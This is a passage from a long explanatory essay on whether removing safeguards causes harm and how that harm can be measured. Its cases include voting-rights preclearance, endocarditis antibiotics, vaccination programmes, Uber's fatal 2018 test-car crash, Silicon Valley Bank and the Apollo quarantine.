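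The effect may also take time to appear. Morris and Miller's estimates grow over time, as do those of Billings and colleagues, which would fit a delay while officials worked out what they could now do. But Cirillo and Milyo find no harm in data that run to 2024. The Brennan Center says that bitter redistricting fights may explain much of the increase in the national gap in 2022. Komisarchik and White saw a hint of a wider gap in 2020, but were reluctant to draw conclusions from one election held during a pandemic.

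None of these studies found a collapse in Black turnout. They don't settle whether it fell by a percentage point or two relative to white turnout or not at all, and a drop that small can decide a close election.

### Why turnout may be the wrong measure

A law can restrict voting without changing turnout much. Komisarchik and White cite one study which found that at most 0.31% of voters in Michigan and Florida had voted without identification, and another that put the figure at about 0.45%. Even if a strict law had stopped all of them from voting, a study that can't reliably detect a change of one percentage point would probably miss the drop in turnout.

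Turnout also doesn't measure the effort it takes to vote. Someone who loses a day's pay to get an identity card and then votes looks the same in the data as someone who already had one. New restrictions may also anger some people into voting, which would hide the effect on the people they stopped. Komisarchik and White found only weak signs of such a backlash, and Cirillo and Milyo found no support for it.

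More importantly, much of the Justice Department's review work concerned *vote dilution*, in which people can vote freely but officials arrange the election so that their votes count for less. Most of the changes it reviewed didn't concern access to the ballot, and only five of its 76 objections between 2000 and 2012 were directly about registration procedures.

Ginsburg gives several examples. In 2003, after Black members won a majority on the school board of Charleston County, South Carolina, for the first time, the county proposed electing the whole board countywide. The Justice Department blocked the plan. In 2008 the city of Calera, in Shelby County itself, redrew its map to eliminate its only district with a Black majority. The department objected, but the city held the election anyway, and the district's Black councilman lost his seat. It took another federal action to restore the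 district. Neither change would necessarily have affected turnout.

Researchers therefore need to look at who wins. Komisarchik and White found no clear change in how many formerly covered counties had a Black member of Congress, and they cite another study that found new district maps there had not reduced minority representation. Both results support the view that the ruling did less damage than critics feared. But Billings and colleagues quote a civil rights group's estimate that more than 85% of preclearance work was local, so a study of city councils and school boards would be a better test, though it would have to cover thousands of small elections.

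### What happens when the other safeguard changes

All four studies measured the effect of ending preclearance while people could still sue under Section 2. Shapiro gave this right to sue as a reason the country no longer needed preclearance. The case against North Carolina's law partly supports him, since the plaintiffs won, but it took them three years. Ginsburg had warned that an illegal rule could stay in force for several elections before anyone gathered enough evidence to challenge it.

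The Supreme Court weakened that second safeguard in April 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Louisiana v. Callais* that Louisiana's congressional map, which had a second majority-Black district, was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. The Court left Section 2 in place but set a stricter standard for claims under it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Leave Little of Voting Rights Act Left After New Ruling*. NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026) describes the decision as all but gutting the act, but the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court strikes down race-based redistricting map in Louisiana* (2026) says the Court stopped short of that.

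Losing one safeguard matters more when the others are weak, so if lawsuits become much harder to win, estimates from 2013 to 2024 may understate the future harm from losing preclearance. Komisarchik and White had already warned that their results might not hold if the rest of the act changed.

The effect of *Callais* will also be harder to measure. The 2013 ruling changed the law in only some counties, but Section 2 applies everywhere, so the new standard reached every state on the same day. Researchers could compare places that had lost Section 2 lawsuits with places that had never faced one, but they would have to assume that both groups would have changed in the same way without *Callais*.

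## Can a safeguard be removed as a test?

Researchers who studied preclearance had no control over how the Supreme Court removed it. A manager whose presses still have interlocks can plan the removal, choosing which presses lose them, for how long, and which keep them for comparison. But the clearest evidence from such a test would be injuries, so the manager should first estimate how many to expect.

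### What the test costs

If accidents happen at random and we expect m of them during the test, then

chance of at least one accident = 1 − e^(−m)

This chance is 95% when e^(−m) is 0.05, which makes m about 3. To have a 95% chance of exposing a needed safeguard, the test must therefore run long enough for three accidents to be expected. A 50% chance requires 0.7 expected accidents, and a 99% chance requires 4.6.

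The accident rate affects how long the test takes, but not this number. In the press example, a press that needs its interlock would injure an average of 0.1 people a year without it, so the test takes 30 machine-years, such as 30 years on one press or one year on 30 presses.

A shorter test is less likely to injure someone, but it provides little evidence. If one press needs its interlock, running it without the interlock for three years carries a 26% chance of an injury. Three years without an injury would lower a 50% belief that the interlock is needed only to 43%.

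The manager can limit the test to one injury by refitting every interlock after the first, which lowers the expected number from 3 to 0.95. But this works only if injuries are apparent at once. If thirty presses run without interlocks for a year, and each injury takes more than a year to show, the test will be over before anyone learns of the first one.

When the harm has other causes, removing a safeguard must do more harm before the effect can be detected. Suppose a region has 100 cases of an illness in an average year. Chance alone will usually put the count anywhere between 80 and 120, so three extra cases would go unnoticed. Removing a safeguard would have to cause about 40 extra cases to have a 95% chance of pushing the count above that range.

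Nobody would accept three expected reactor accidents to find out whether a plant needs its emergency pumps. Such a test is easier to accept when the harm is small and reversible, and when the people who may suffer it have freely agreed to it. An office could turn off its spam filter under these conditions. A press operator could also agree to work without a guard, but a lost finger is permanent and an employee may find it hard to refuse.

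### Randomised withdrawal

Doctors face the same problem as the manager when patients take antidepressants to prevent another episode of depression. If a patient has been well for two years, the drug may be working, or the patient may no longer need it. In a *randomised withdrawal* trial, everyone starts on the treatment and researchers choose at random who will stop.

ANTLER, a British trial, recruited 478 patients from 150 general practices. They had had at least two episodes of depression and had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months, but felt well enough to consider stopping. The trial's protocol, *A randomised controlled trial assessing the use of citalopram, sertraline, fluoxetine*, describes how one group kept taking their antidepressant while the other switched to an identical placebo after a two-month taper. Neither the patients nor the researchers assessing them were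 meant to know who was in which group. Researchers checked for relapse five times over a year.

Lewis and colleagues published the trial's main results in 2021. Stopping antidepressants raised the risk of relapse, but more than 40% of those who stopped did not relapse during the year, according to *Neuropsychological markers of antidepressant action*, a later analysis of the trial. So the drugs were preventing relapses in the group as a whole, though many patients could do without them for at least a year. The trial provides no way to identify those patients in advance.

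A relapse is hard to interpret because stopping an antidepressant can itself cause anxiety, poor sleep and low mood. Researchers using a questionnaire may mistake these withdrawal effects for a return of depression, which would make the drug look more protective than it was. Patients who notice withdrawal symptoms may also guess that they are on the placebo, and worrying about this could affect their mood. A slow taper reduces both problems. Timing also helps distinguish withdrawal from relapse, since withdrawal effects should be most common in the first weeks after the taper and relapses should continue through the year, but the two can overlap.

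A patient deciding whether to stop a drug has reason to care about both withdrawal effects and relapse, but the two call for different responses. A slower taper may prevent withdrawal effects, whereas someone who relapses may need to go back on the drug. Operators who have come to rely on an interlock could suffer a temporary harm similar to withdrawal after it is removed.

### Antibiotics before dental work

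In 2008, England withdrew a safeguard against infective endocarditis from the whole country, with no comparison group. This rare infection of the heart's lining usually affects the valves and kills about 30% of patients within a year. Dental work can let bacteria from the mouth into the blood, so from 1955 the American Heart Association recommended antibiotics beforehand for people whose hearts were vulnerable to infection. Other countries adopted similar advice.

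In March 2008 NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, advised dentists to stop giving the antibiotics. It explained why in a later review (NICE, 2024). Nobody had properly investigated whether the antibiotics worked in people, and regular toothbrushing almost certainly posed a greater risk than a single dental procedure. NICE also thought that allergic reactions to the antibiotics might kill more people than the antibiotics saved. American and European heart specialists continued to recommend the antibiotics for patients at the highest risk.

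NICE probably overestimated the danger of the antibiotics. *Endocarditis prevention* (Thornhill, Prendergast and colleagues, 2024) reports that NICE assumed 20 fatal reactions per million prescriptions, based on data from 1968 and 1984 that covered every kind and dose of penicillin. At that rate, 3 million single doses of the drug dentists used would have caused 60 deaths, but later British records showed none. If doctors reported deaths reliably, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the death rate at about one per million.

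After the new guideline, prescriptions fell by 88%. Dayer and colleagues (2015), in *Incidence of infective endocarditis in England, 2000-13*, found that by March 2013 there were 35 more cases a month than expected from the earlier trend. The increase appeared in both high-risk and lower-risk people. They said their data did not establish a cause. A 2011 study by some of the same researchers had found no clear increase beyond the existing trend.

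Cases had been rising for years, and *Temporal association between invasive procedures and infective endocarditis* lists other possible reasons: an ageing population, more implanted heart devices, drug injection and better detection. A NICE-commissioned critique of the 2015 study concluded that the trend might have changed at several dates and that the published estimates were probably too high.

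Quan, Muller-Pebody and colleagues (2020), in *Investigation of the impact of the NICE guidelines regarding antibiotic prophylaxis*, showed how easily this kind of analysis can mislead. They tested 238 months as if each were the date of a new guideline, and found a statistically significant increase in the trend after 230 of them.

This can happen whenever a rising count follows a curve. Suppose the count t years into a 20-year record is t². For any date c, the best straight line through the earlier years rises by c a year, and the best line through the later years rises by c + 20 a year. The second line is steeper by 20 a year whichever date we choose, although nothing special happened on any of them.

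When Quan and colleagues estimated the date of the change from the data, the best fit for all cases was about three years after the guideline. For high-risk patients, it ranged from January 2000 to May 2015, depending on the model and the definition of a case. The definition used in the 2015 study also produced a steeper rise after 2010 than two others, perhaps because it could count a patient's return to hospital as a new case. There was also no sign that mouth bacteria were causing a growing share of infections, as they should have been if people were falling ill because dentists had stopped giving them antibiotics.

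These results undermine the claim that the guideline caused 35 extra cases a month, but a smaller effect could have gone undetected. By the broadest definition, England had 2,456 cases in the year before the change, and chance could move such a count by about 100 either way. Thornhill and colleagues, including Dayer, want NICE to restore the antibiotics for high-risk patients. They estimate that this would prevent between 41 and 261 cases a year in the whole UK. An effect of 41 would be too small to distinguish from chance variation, and even 261 is well below the 420 a year implied by the 2015 study, which covered only England.

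Later studies provide better evidence because they follow individual patients. In a *case-crossover* study, researchers compare the period just before each patient fell ill with an earlier period for the same patient, so lasting differences between patients cancel out. In one such study of Americans with employer health insurance, Thornhill and colleagues found that having a tooth pulled multiplied high-risk patients' odds of endocarditis in the next 30 days by about 11.

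These high-risk patients received antibiotics for only a third of their invasive procedures, although American guidelines recommend them, so the researchers could compare procedures with and without antibiotics. Antibiotics roughly halved the odds of infection. A similar study of patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, found a larger reduction when it compared different patients, but its case-crossover result was too uncertain to rule out the possibility that antibiotics had no effect. A Swedish study found no link between dental work and endocarditis, though only six of its 240 infected patients had had a tooth out.

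NICE cites a pooled analysis in which antibiotics cut the risk by 59%, but notes that all the new studies were observational. Patients who received antibiotics may have had better care in other ways. The diseased tooth may also have caused some infections that researchers attributed to its removal.

A randomised trial could settle this, but it would have to be huge. If antibiotics cut the risk by 60% and dentists must give them for 1,536 procedures to prevent one infection, as in the study of employers' insurance, a trial would need about 28,000 procedures in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. Together, the two groups would include about as many invasive procedures as high-risk patients in the UK have in a year. We would expect about 30 infections without antibiotics and 12 with them, so about 18 people would fall ill because of the trial. Thornhill and colleagues report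 that British attempts to run such a trial failed because of the numbers, the logistics and the cost.

In the meantime, NICE reviewed the evidence in 2015 and kept its recommendation, but in 2016 it changed the wording slightly to say that antibiotics were not recommended "routinely". NICE's overview says the word was added for consistency with another recommendation. But *A change in the NICE guidelines on antibiotic prophylaxis*, an update from the British Heart Valve Society, says the change followed approaches from Chris Philp, a member of parliament, and the widow of a patient who had died of endocarditis after dental work without antibiotics. Their argument included the disputed figure of 35 cases a month.

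In 2024 a coroner raised concerns about the death of a 79-year-old who had developed endocarditis after having a tooth out without antibiotics. NICE judged that the evidence was still too weak for firm conclusions, but added a link to advice from the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme. The second edition of that advice, *Antibiotic Prophylaxis Against Infective Endocarditis* (2026), advises dentists to offer antibiotics to high-risk patients before extractions and oral surgery, but does not recommend them for people at moderate risk.

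So Britain has brought back part of the safeguard after 18 years. Even Thornhill and colleagues think it was right to stop giving antibiotics to people at moderate risk, who outnumber those at high risk by about nine to one. NICE therefore seems to have been right about most patients, though it may have been wrong about those at high risk.

### Why the first years can be quiet

A *quiet period* is the time between removing a needed safeguard and the first visible harm. On the press, the quiet period lasts ten years on average, but its actual length is a matter of luck, and the danger stays the same throughout. With some infectious diseases, the danger grows during the quiet period.

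Suppose a person with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. An outbreak can then grow only if more than 1 in 15 people, or 6.7%, are susceptible, because otherwise each case infects no more than about one other person. If vaccination falls when 5% of people are susceptible, and that share grows by 0.2 percentage points a year as unprotected children are born, it will take more than eight years to reach 6.7%. Until then, any outbreak will tend to die out, and people may take this as proof that less vaccination is enough.

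Epidemiologists call a similar lull the *honeymoon period*. They usually mean the time after a mass vaccination campaign, or after a disease has died out locally, when few people catch the disease but the number of people the vaccine missed is growing. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that people see less risk because cases are rare, while the risk of a major outbreak is increasing. Its examples are measles in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

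After measles vaccination was introduced in one district of Burundi, there were small outbreaks and then a large epidemic. *A ‘post-honeymoon’ measles epidemic in Burundi* compared reports of measles and chickenpox to check that the epidemic wasn't just a result of better reporting. If clinics had only started recording more illness, reports of both diseases should have risen together, but they didn't.

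Counting cases during a honeymoon period can't show how long it will last. *Rubella vaccination in India* measures the period as the number of months from the vaccine's introduction to the first sizeable outbreak, and notes that this measure can serve only as a warning to other areas. Health officials can learn more by testing blood samples to estimate how many people are susceptible, because that number rises before cases do.

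### The hepatitis B birth dose

Hepatitis B has a longer delay because the infection can go unnoticed for decades. About 90% of babies infected around birth develop a chronic infection, often with no symptoms at first. If untreated, they have up to a 25% lifetime risk of liver cancer. The United States has recommended a vaccine dose for every newborn since 1991, and the American Academy of Pediatrics credits the vaccination programme with a 99% fall in childhood cases.

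On 5 December 2025, the committee that advises the US government on vaccines voted 8–3 to end the universal recommendation for a hepatitis B dose at birth. Babies whose mothers tested positive or had an unknown status would still get the dose, but parents and doctors would decide for the rest. According to Mondaq's *Navigating Clinical Practice With The CDC Advisory Committee On Immunization Practices*, supporters wanted more choice and fewer medical interventions early in life, and pointed out that most pregnant women are now tested. Opponents replied that a test can miss an infection, especially one caught late in pregnancy. The test and the birth dose are overlapping safeguards, and the universal recommendation began partly because it had been hard to target the babies who most needed vaccinating.

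A federal court suspended the vote in March 2026, which restored the universal recommendation for the time being. An appeals court heard the government's challenge to part of the ruling in October, according to *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling* (Masters, 2026).

The share of newborns vaccinated within a day of birth fell from 79.8% in 2022 to 65.6% by June 2026. Masters, who led the study of 1.3 million infants behind these figures, found that the decline began in July 2023, before the vote. As with endocarditis, the earlier trend makes it hard to isolate the effect of the policy. The vote may still have made matters worse. The committee had not changed its advice for babies whose mothers had tested positive, but Levin-Scherz (2026) reports in *Decrease in hepatitis B newborn vaccination could lead to disease resurgence* that coverage among these babies fell to 93.9% in early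 2026, after holding at 97–98% through 2025.

Researchers have modelled the policy rather than wait for liver cancers to show whether it was a mistake. The Pulse of NH's *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable* describes a simulation that followed 3.6 million babies to the age of 20. It considered only how to vaccinate babies whose mothers test negative. Leaving the decision to parents and doctors increased chronic infections by 83%, while giving all these babies their first dose at two months increased them by 19%. Both increases are from a low base and depend on how many parents would later have their children vaccinated. The simulation stops before most of the resulting liver disease would appear.

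### Planning a removal

Suppose a regulator oversees 300 similar presses and wants to know whether they need their interlocks. It could pick 30 at random to run without interlocks for a year and compare those presses with the other 270. Because the selection would be random, the regulator would not have to assume parallel trends, as researchers using difference-in-differences do.

NICE could have done something similar by asking a random half of England's regions to stop the antibiotics two years before the rest. Anything else that was increasing endocarditis would have affected both halves. Two years would probably have been long enough to detect an effect as large as 261 cases a year, but not one as small as 41.

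The regulator should remove the safeguard in stages, but each stage has to be large and long enough to show whether the safeguard is needed. If it removes the interlock from one press for a year, it should expect only 0.1 injuries even if the interlock is needed, so a year without injuries would not justify moving on to ten presses. It also has to watch for longer than the harm takes to appear. A few months might be enough for endocarditis, but measles could take a decade, and the final harm from hepatitis B appears too late to inform the decision.

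In such cases, watching for an earlier and less serious event helps. The regulator could disable the part of each interlock that stops the ram but leave the sensor on to record each time an operator reaches in. If one reach in ten would cause an injury, a test long enough to have a 95% chance of recording a reach would cause only 0.3 injuries on average, or about 0.1 if the regulator restores the interlocks after the first reach. Operators must know that the ram won't stop for them, and they may be more careful at first, so the regulator should not rely on data from the early months.

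The regulator also needs to decide in advance what result would make it restore the interlocks. If NICE and its critics had agreed before 2008 on how to define a case and how large an increase would matter, they would have had less to argue about afterwards. A higher trigger causes fewer false alarms but misses more real increases. If a region averages 100 cases of an illness a year, chance alone will bring the count to at least 110 in about one year in six, and to at least 120 in about one year in forty.

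Finally, the regulator has to be able to put the safeguard back quickly. For the presses, this means storing the interlocks and retaining technicians who know how to fit them. Restoring vaccination is slower. *Measles outbreak risk in Pakistan* notes that organising a campaign during Malawi's 2010 outbreak took about two months, and measles can spread widely in that time. Parents also have to be willing to bring their children. In the United States, about a third of newborns were still not getting the hepatitis B birth dose three months after the court restored the recommendation.

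## Which removals were later judged mistakes, and which were not?

Most people who stop a vaccination programme or switch off a safety device do so because they think it is no longer worth having. Few set the removal up as a test, and other people decide later whether they were right.

Later judgements of a removal depend heavily on its outcome. Suppose a manager checks a press thoroughly, finds only a 1% chance that it needs its interlock, and removes it. If an operator then loses a finger, people will call the removal a mistake, though it may have been a reasonable decision with an unlucky result. A manager who removes an interlock without checking and has no accidents will escape criticism. To judge a removal fairly, we need to know what people could have found out beforehand as well as what happened afterwards.

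### Whooping cough in Japan

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that can last for months and is most dangerous to babies. Japan began vaccinating against it in the late 1940s. By 1974 the disease had almost disappeared, with 393 cases and no deaths that year, according to US government figures in ContagionLive's *Pertussis and other diseases could return if vaccination rates lag*.

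Japan's whooping cough vaccine contained whole killed bacteria. It caused fever in about one child in ten and redness at the injection site in more than half, according to *Vaccine chronicle in Japan*. In the mid-1970s, when the country was already arguing about injuries from the smallpox vaccine, news reports linked the whooping cough vaccine to neurological damage. Then two infants died within 24 hours of receiving it, and the government suspended its use.

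Besides raising fears about the vaccine, activists said Japan no longer needed it because there was practically no whooping cough left (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998, *Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control*). But nearly 80% of infants were getting the vaccine at the time, so the low case count could not show what would happen without it.

Better evidence was available. Studies in the Faroe Islands in the 1920s and in Michigan in the early 1930s had already shown that whooping cough vaccines worked, according to *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*. The 393 cases also showed that the bacterium was still in Japan.

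The two deaths were harder to interpret. If doctors vaccinated a million babies, and one in 100,000 babies of that age died on any given day, about ten would die within a day of their injection even if the vaccine were harmless. Officials needed to know whether more babies were dying after vaccination than would have died anyway, and they could not learn that from two deaths. Gangarosa and colleagues report that American expert bodies later found no proof that the vaccine caused brain damage or sudden infant death.

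The suspension lasted only two months, according to *Bordetella pertussis population dynamics and phylogeny in Japan*. But when vaccination resumed, the government raised the starting age from three months to two years, which left out the babies who most needed protection. Many parents also did not have their children vaccinated. Coverage among infants fell to 10% by 1976, and in 1979 an epidemic caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. In 1981 Japan began switching to an acellular vaccine, which contains only parts of the bacterium and causes fewer reactions, and cases fell sharply.

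According to *Acellular pertussis vaccines in Japan* (2005), these events showed the public that the old vaccine had been beneficial. A rise and fall in one country could have had other causes, so Gangarosa and colleagues compared countries. Hungary, Poland, East Germany and the United States had kept vaccinating, and whooping cough was 10 to 100 times less common there than in eight countries where opposition had disrupted vaccination or kept it low. In Sweden, one of the eight, a leading doctor had argued in 1967 that social and medical progress had made the disease milder. Swedish vaccination coverage fell from 90% in 1974 to 12% in 1979. In the early 1980s, more than 3% of Swedish children under five caught whooping cough each year.

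Gangarosa and colleagues warn that these ratios are rough because countries diagnose and report the disease differently. They chose the eight countries because published research had already documented harm to their vaccination programmes, so a country where vaccination lapsed briefly and nothing happened might not have been included. Even so, epidemics followed when vaccination fell, and cases fell again when it recovered. That pattern is hard to explain unless the vaccine was preventing a great deal of disease.

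It is less clear which of Japan's decisions was the mistake. A two-month pause to investigate two deaths is easy to defend, and it can't by itself explain an epidemic four years later. Withholding the vaccine from babies did more damage, as did the loss of public trust, which lifting the suspension could not restore. The critics' complaints also helped bring about the safer vaccine.

### Uber's test cars in Tempe

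On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, had an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

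Uber had given up two safeguards. Volvo had fitted the car with a system that warned the driver of a collision ahead and braked if the driver didn't respond. Uber's engineers switched it off whenever their own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The brakes also could not prioritize one of two conflicting commands.

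The other safeguard was a second employee, who until the autumn of 2017 sat beside the driver and recorded anything unusual on a laptop while the driver watched the road. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the freed employees to put more cars on the road.

These reasons made the safeguards inconvenient or expensive, but they weren't evidence that the cars were safe without them. The company did have a reassuring record. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Since September 2016, they had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle had hit the test car.

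That record could not show much about deaths. The route was 11.2 miles long, so 50,000 trips come to about 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, if no one died over that distance, the upper limit on the death rate is about one every 190,000 miles. American drivers kill a pedestrian roughly once every 500 million miles. The cars could therefore have been more than two thousand times as deadly to pedestrians as ordinary drivers, and no one could have told from the record. The trips before the autumn of 2017 also had two people in the car, so they were weak evidence of how safe it would be with one.

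Uber had more useful evidence from other sources. Its test drivers often encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for this danger, but the software did not account for it. Each car also had a camera that filmed the driver. Supervisors seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a problem, but they still caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Researchers had also known for decades that people are bad at monitoring an automated system that rarely fails.

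The table sets what the car did against what Volvo's system would have done in a simulation that Volvo ran afterwards.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Reclassifies her repeatedly, discarding the record of her movement each time | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Warns the driver |
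| 1.5 | Plans to steer around her | |
| 1.4 | | Brakes |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds off braking for one second in case it is a false alarm | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |

Even after the one-second delay, Uber's system would not brake hard, because its designers had allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision altogether. Otherwise, they relied on the driver. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

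Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed at which Volvo's system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a moving dummy, and the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

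The NTSB concluded that Uber had increased the risk by disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it and by withdrawing the second employee. But it named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. These findings are compatible, because either an attentive driver or automatic braking would probably have saved the woman. Uber had relied on the driver alone, and its own videos showed that drivers were sometimes inattentive.

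When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it restored both safeguards. The conflict that had led Uber to switch off the brakes was real, but its engineers had fixed it by moving their radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands should take priority.

### Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the United States imposed stricter rules on banks with more than $50 billion in assets. Among other things, these banks had to hold more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) and more cash or assets they could sell quickly. In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold to $250 billion. The next year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, loosened its rules for most large banks below the very biggest.

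Supporters of the removal argued that medium-sized banks did not threaten the whole financial system and that the rules cost these banks too much. No American bank with more than $50 billion in assets had failed for a decade. But the strict rules had been in force for most of that time, so people who thought the rules were working could cite the same record.

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion in assets, took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. These bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond paying 1.5% a year is worth about 80% of its face value once new bonds pay 4%. Rates rose quickly in 2022, and by the end of the year the bank had about $15 billion in losses that it hadn't had to record, compared with about $16 billion in shareholders' equity. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, and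 regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of the failure seven weeks later. It put most of the blame on the bank's managers and directors, and some on its own supervisors, who had not acted forcefully enough. It also blamed the looser rules and a change in supervisors' attitude. It wrote that the stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

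Critics thought even this went too far. *A mea culpa from the Fed*, published by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases. The bank would also have needed much more capital to cover losses of $15 billion. The stress tests required of large banks would not necessarily have exposed the problem either, because the severe scenario for 2022 was a recession in which interest rates stayed near zero.

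However, a requirement to keep more cash might have forced the managers to deal with the problem before their customers noticed it. The change in supervisors' attitude could have mattered even more, but it is difficult to measure. Bankregblog writes in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* that the review's most interesting conclusions are "also the most nebulous".

The reviewers also had a stake in the answer. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official who led the review, had taken office after the rules were loosened and wanted tighter ones. His colleagues had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame only their supervision or their interest rate decisions. Two other large banks, Signature and First Republic, failed that spring, but most of the banks that benefited from the looser rules survived.

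The loosening is therefore harder to call a mistake than the decisions in Japan or Tempe. Volvo's simulation could replay the crash with the safeguard restored, but nobody had an equivalent for the bank. The bank might have survived under the old rules, or it might have failed under either set.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve signalled an overhaul of the rules for medium-sized lenders, as Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank's collapse* reported. Regulators proposed tougher capital rules that July, and banks lobbied hard against them. Barr outlined a weaker version in September 2024, but regulators had adopted neither version when he gave up his supervisory post in February 2025. His successor, Michelle Bowman, favoured lighter rules.

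### Smallpox vaccination in the United States

Smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected. The last outbreak in the United States was in 1949, but doctors kept vaccinating children for more than twenty years in case a traveller brought the disease back.

The smallpox vaccine contained a live virus and was more dangerous than most vaccines. Michael Lane and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that about 14 million vaccinations in 1968 had led to complications in 572 people and nine deaths. The paediatrician Henry Kempe had been arguing since 1965 that routine vaccination was now doing more harm than good. In 1971 the US Public Health Service agreed and recommended ending it.

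Unlike the factory manager, the health officials knew roughly how many people the safeguard was killing, so they could work out how large the danger had to be to justify keeping it. In early 1972, a pilgrim returning from Iraq started an outbreak in Yugoslavia that infected about 175 people and killed 35. At nine vaccine deaths a year, routine vaccination in the United States would have had to stop an outbreak of that size about every four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

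The officials could not estimate the frequency of such outbreaks from America's own record, because its population was vaccinated. But they knew that travellers had repeatedly brought smallpox into Europe, and that health workers there had usually contained it by isolating patients and vaccinating the people around them. The vaccine can protect people even a few days after exposure, so doctors could wait for a case to appear before using it. The Yugoslav outbreak also showed the limits of routine vaccination, because it began while Yugoslavia was still vaccinating its children.

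After the United States ended routine smallpox vaccination, no traveller brought the disease into the country. American doctors went on vaccinating travellers and health workers for a time, and a worldwide eradication campaign was quickly shrinking the area where smallpox still spread. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

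People now generally regard the decision as correct, partly because the eradication campaign succeeded. If the campaign had stalled, the number of unprotected Americans would have grown every year, and a later outbreak might have been much harder to contain. People could then have judged the decision a mistake, even though it was based on the same evidence.

Ending smallpox vaccination did cause one known harm. The vaccine also protects against mpox, a related and usually milder infection, so anyone who asked only whether smallpox might return would have missed the risk of more mpox. In 2010 Anne Rimoin and colleagues reported that mpox had become about 20 times more common in part of the Democratic Republic of Congo in the three decades after smallpox vaccination ended there.

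### The astronauts' quarantine

When Apollo 11 returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA isolated the crew until 21 days after they had left the lunar surface. Scientists thought it very unlikely that anything lived on the Moon, but an unknown organism could have done enormous damage on Earth.

Laboratory workers then tested for the hazard itself. They exposed mice, quail, fish, insects and plants to lunar material, tried to grow microbes from it, and monitored the astronauts for signs of infection. They found no evidence of life. NASA repeated the quarantine for Apollo 12 and Apollo 14 (Apollo 13 did not land on the Moon), then dropped it before Apollo 15 in 1971.

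These tests gave NASA direct evidence about the danger without the safeguard, because quarantine does not protect a mouse injected with lunar dust. Neither the Japanese activists nor Uber had such evidence. The tests could not rule out an organism that harmed only some untested species or took years to cause harm, but the Moon's lack of air and liquid water made such an organism even less plausible.

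The quarantine was also much weaker than it appeared. The historian Dagomar Degroot examined NASA's records for a 2023 article in the journal *Isis* and found that the quarantine had leaked. Laboratory equipment failed, and two dozen workers were exposed to lunar material and had to go into quarantine. Before that, recovery crews had opened the Apollo 11 capsule in the Pacific, which would have let out any organisms in its air.

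If the Moon had held something dangerous, the quarantine might well have failed to contain it. But the leaks also strengthen the case for ending the quarantine, because they had probably already exposed people and the ocean to lunar dust without apparent harm. If the quarantine had been perfect, the absence of any lunar disease would have told us little.

As far as anyone can tell, NASA was right to end the lunar quarantine, because there was nothing to contain. Quarantine may still be needed for material from elsewhere in space, such as Mars, which may once have been much more hospitable to life than the Moon.

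### When malaria came back, and when it didn't

Malaria is unusual because researchers have collected dozens of cases in which control weakened or ended. *Malaria resurgence*, a literature review by Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012), identified 75 cases in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s in which malaria rose for more than one season after control measures had suppressed it. Published accounts attributed 68 of these resurgences at least partly to weakened control programmes. Some programmes had run short of money, been carried out carelessly, or been disrupted by war or disaster. In 17 cases, the programme had been stopped deliberately.

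Sri Lanka is the best-known example. Spraying houses with insecticide helped cut malaria from 2.8 million cases in 1946 to 17 in 1963, 11 of them caught abroad. The country stopped spraying in 1964, following international guidance, and by 1969 it had 538,000 cases. In Zanzibar, spraying cut the share of people infected from 76% to under 5% by 1967. The president, Sheikh Karume, then suspended it because he believed Africans were "malaria-proof". Six years later, 54% of people on the main island were infected.

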